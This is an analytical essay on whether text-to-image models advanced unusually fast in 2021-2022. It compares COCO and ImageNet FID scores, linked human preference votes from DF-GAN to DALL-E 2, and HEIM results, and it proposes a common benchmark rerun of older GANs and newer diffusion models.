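XMC-GAN's FID of 9.33 is better than DALL-E 2's 10.39, although DALL-E 2 came out fifteen months later. The main reason is almost certainly training data. XMC-GAN was trained on COCO's own photographs and captions, so it could learn their framing, clutter and mix of subjects, while DALL-E 2 learned from other images.

Three models in the published tables have scores both with and without training on COCO, which gives a rough idea of the size of this advantage. Fine-tuning CogView2's transformer on COCO lowered its FID from 24.0 to 17.5, a factor of 1.4. The factor is 1.6 for Make-A-Scene and 3.3 for LAFITE. If XMC-GAN lost a similar advantage, its FID would rise to between about 13 and 31, which is worse than DALL-E 2's even at the low end. The range is wide because the three models differ so much, and none of them was built like XMC-GAN.

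DALL-E 2's training data may have included some COCO photographs from the web. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* reports that the model's FID rose slightly, to 10.87, after the team removed the overlapping photographs from the reference set. Some of that rise would come simply from using a smaller reference set.

No human study compares XMC-GAN with DALL-E 2. The closest evidence is a page of samples on which Nichol and colleagues set XMC-GAN's images beside those of DALL-E and GLIDE. They judged GLIDE's to be more realistic, although XMC-GAN's FID is about three points better. This is weak evidence for the same conclusion, because they were judging their own model and knew which images it had made.

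### Human votes from DF-GAN to DALL-E 2

Ramesh and colleagues asked five people to compare DF-GAN's images with DALL-E's for the same captions. The majority found DALL-E's image more realistic in 90.0% of cases and a better match to the caption in 93.3%. DF-GAN nevertheless has the better FID, by more than six points.

DALL-E's loss of fine detail explains part of the disagreement. DALL-E was up to two points behind the GANs, but it was about six points ahead when the team slightly blurred all the images, including the real photographs. DALL-E also had an advantage in the vote, because a network related to CLIP had picked each of its images from 512 candidates.

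This vote can be linked to OpenAI's later ones, and the table converts each result into rating points. The DF-GAN conversion starts from an estimate of how often a single judge would have preferred DALL-E, assuming that all five judged independently and had the same preferences. The GLIDE figure is based on the sampling setting closest to the DF-GAN study's. That setting gives a slightly larger gap than the tougher one behind the earlier estimate of 330 points.

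| Step | Realism | Match to the caption |
|---|---|---|
| DF-GAN to DALL-E | +194 | +229 |
| DALL-E to GLIDE | +363 | +156 |
| GLIDE to DALL-E 2 | −8 | −33 |
| Total | +549 | +352 |

Diffusion accounted for only part of these large gains. Most of the improvement in caption match came from the step from a GAN to a transformer trained on 250 million captioned images, while most of the improvement in realism came from the later step to a guided diffusion model. The totals are rough because the judges and questions changed between studies. The comparisons also start with DF-GAN, so they can't show whether earlier progress had been slower.

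### Did different abilities improve together?

In *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2023), Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues tested 26 models on the same prompts, using both automatic metrics and human ratings. Their benchmark, HEIM, covers twelve aspects of image generation. By their count, earlier work had covered only 11% of the combinations of model and aspect.

HEIM can't show the transition because it includes none of the early GANs (AttnGAN, DM-GAN, DF-GAN, XMC-GAN and LAFITE) and lacks the original DALL-E, GLIDE and Imagen. Its only GAN is GigaGAN, which Adobe built in 2023. More than half of its models are Stable Diffusion or variants of it. But HEIM can show whether a model that is good in one respect is usually good in others, and so whether one score could represent overall progress.

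The table shows the average win rate for each kind of model. A win rate is the chance that a model beats another drawn at random from the 26. Alignment is how well the image matches the prompt, quality is realism, originality is how original the images seemed to raters, and reasoning covers objects, counts and positions.

| Kind | Models | Alignment | Quality | Originality | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
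| Diffusion | 21 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Token by token | 4 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| GAN (GigaGAN) | 1 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.63 |

Across the 26 models, alignment and reasoning correlate at 0.75, and quality correlates with each of them at 0.50. Originality is nearly unrelated to alignment (0.08) and slightly negatively related to quality (−0.25) and reasoning (−0.21).

Even the correlation of 0.75 overstates how closely alignment and reasoning are related, because Lee and colleagues measure both with CLIP score and human ratings of how well the image matches the prompt. Much of the correlation also comes from three extreme models. It drops to 0.36 without DALL-E 2, which scores highest on both, and the two weakest models.

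The abilities of the Stable Diffusion models released in 2022 changed in different directions. From version 1.4 to version 2.1, the win rate for reasoning rose from 0.67 to 0.70, while alignment fell from 0.69 to 0.31 and originality from 0.64 to 0.10. Win rates reflect only which model scores higher, so small differences between similar models can change them a lot. Still, whether the models seemed to improve slightly or get much worse depended on which ability was tracked.

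HEIM's results are more favorable to FID than some earlier evidence. FID had a correlation of 0.59 with human ratings of realism, while CLIP score had a correlation of 0.42 with human ratings of how well images matched the prompt. Lee and colleagues call the overall agreement weak. FID's correlation makes it somewhat informative for comparing a broad range of models, but is too low to settle a dispute about the size of one advance.

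### The case for steady progress

The strongest evidence for steady progress is the joined COCO series. After XMC-GAN, the best FID improved by 0.27 halvings a year, almost exactly the pace of 2017 to 2020. Diffusion models also shared the top results with other kinds of models. Make-A-Scene, a transformer, reached a zero-shot FID of 11.84 three months after the diffusion model GLIDE reached 12.24. On ImageNet, the best GAN already matched diffusion models on precision in 2021. GigaGAN ranked in the middle of the models tested in HEIM, which also suggests that a GAN with enough data and computing power could keep up with many diffusion models.

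On this reading, the main changes in 2021 were in the scale of the training data and the use of guidance, which also works for transformers. DALL-E 2 is then a typical step, since it improved on GLIDE in FID and variety but not in realism.

The case for steady progress depends on treating a model trained for COCO and one that never trained on it as directly comparable. The estimates for XMC-GAN suggest that this hides most of the difference between them. The case also depends on an FID comparison in which DF-GAN scored better than DALL-E, although people overwhelmingly preferred DALL-E. And the joined series isn't steady, because XMC-GAN's jump is the largest in it. Someone who trusts that series should conclude that there was a break and that it came from a GAN in January 2021.

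### The case for a trend break

The zero-shot column is the natural place to look for a break, because it measures how well a model handles captions from a source it wasn't trained on, which people now expect of an image generator. FID in this column fell by 1.9 halvings in fifteen months. The step from DALL-E to GLIDE is the best single piece of evidence for a break, since more data or computing power can't explain it. In that step, FID fell by 1.2 halvings, and people clearly preferred GLIDE's images.

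FID may even understate the change, because the bias against diffusion models that Stein and colleagues found probably affects the COCO scores as well.

The main objection is that identifying a break requires an earlier trend for comparison, but the zero-shot series begins in February 2021 and the linked votes begin with DF-GAN. GANs may have been improving just as fast by human judgment before then, without anyone measuring it. Much of the improvement in caption match also came with DALL-E, before diffusion models became dominant.

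The size of the advance also varied by subject. On CUB, a collection of bird photographs, DALL-E's FID was almost 40 points worse than that of the leading earlier model. A generator trained specifically on birds could still imitate that collection far better than a general one.

On balance, the evidence, mainly the GLIDE comparison, suggests that general text-to-image models made an unusually large advance between early 2021 and spring 2022. Guidance accounts for a good part of GLIDE's lead, so the advance came from guided diffusion rather than from diffusion alone. The evidence doesn't show how many years ahead of trend the advance was.

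### The verdicts side by side

| Measure | Apparent verdict on 2021 and 2022 | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| COCO FID, columns joined | A jump by a GAN in January 2021, then the old pace | Some models trained on COCO and others didn't |
| COCO FID, zero-shot | Very fast progress | No trend before 2021 |
| ImageNet FID | A moderate step to diffusion | Features that tend to favour GANs |
| Precision on ImageNet | No gain over the best GAN | The same features, and the choice of $k$ |
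| Recall on ImageNet | A large gain over the best GAN | Earlier, less realistic models also scored high |
| CLIP score | LAFITE, a GAN, ahead of Stable Diffusion | LAFITE trained with CLIP |
| GenEval and GenEval 2 | None | Published comparisons start in 2022 |
| HEIM | None on timing; abilities only partly move together | No early GANs |
| Side-by-side votes | Large gains up to GLIDE, then a pause | No votes before DF-GAN, and different judges |

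### A fair test

Most of these distortions come from comparing scores that different teams produced for different purposes. Rerunning the old models under one procedure could avoid them.

The test would need several models of each kind and from each period. AttnGAN, DM-GAN and DF-GAN would establish the trend before 2021, and XMC-GAN and LAFITE would show how GANs developed after that. DALL-E, CogView2 and Make-A-Scene would represent the transformers, and GLIDE, Stable Diffusion 1.4, DALL-E 2 and Imagen would represent the diffusion models. Getting access to the models would be the hardest part. Google did not release Imagen's code, so Google would have to generate the images itself. The public version of GLIDE is a poor substitute for the full one, because it has 300 million parameters instead of 3.5 billion and OpenAI removed pictures of people from its training data. These differences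 may partly explain its low scores in the study by Otani and colleagues, which used COCO captions.

All the models should get the same prompts, half of them COCO captions and half open-ended requests from users. The results for each half should be reported separately, because GANs trained only on COCO would fail nearly all the open-ended prompts, and any later model would seem to improve suddenly from almost nothing.

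Results by type of prompt would help too. *FLUX-Reason-6M & PRISM-Bench* (2025) reports them for recent models, using seven groups of 100 prompts and separate scores for alignment and aesthetics. One model, JanusPro-7B, scores 83.7 for alignment on composition prompts and 15.5 on prompts that ask for written text, so its average depends heavily on the mix of prompts. However, a vision-language model assigns the scores, and such a model may misjudge the blurred and distorted images of early GANs.

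One script should then take one image per prompt, without rewriting prompts or selecting among candidates. It should save every image in a lossless format, crop and resize them all the same way, and compute FID and DINOv2 distance from equal numbers of images. Every team should get the same number of attempts at tuning guidance or truncation. Repeating the test on versions of a model trained with and without COCO, where both exist, would directly measure the advantage of training on COCO.

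For human evaluation, Otani and colleagues prefer scores for single images, because side-by-side results go out of date as the models compared do. An archive solves this problem by keeping the older models available. Judges could compare each model with the next two in order of quality, with real photographs at the end of the chain, and answer separate questions about realism and the match to the prompt. Twelve models and the photographs would give 23 pairings. At 1,000 comparisons per pairing, the margin of error is about three percentage points in win rate, or 20 to 30 rating points for fairly even matches.

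Otani and colleagues paid five cents per task and collected 15,000 responses in 30 hours. At that price, 1,000 comparisons per pairing for each half of the prompts would cost about $2,300 before fees, a tiny fraction of the cost of training any of the later models.

The earlier GANs are the most important part of the test because they would supply the missing trend. By the linked votes, GLIDE was 557 points ahead of DF-GAN in realism, and it came sixteen months later. That puts GLIDE about four years ahead of schedule if GANs had been gaining 100 points a year before then, but on schedule if they had been gaining 400.
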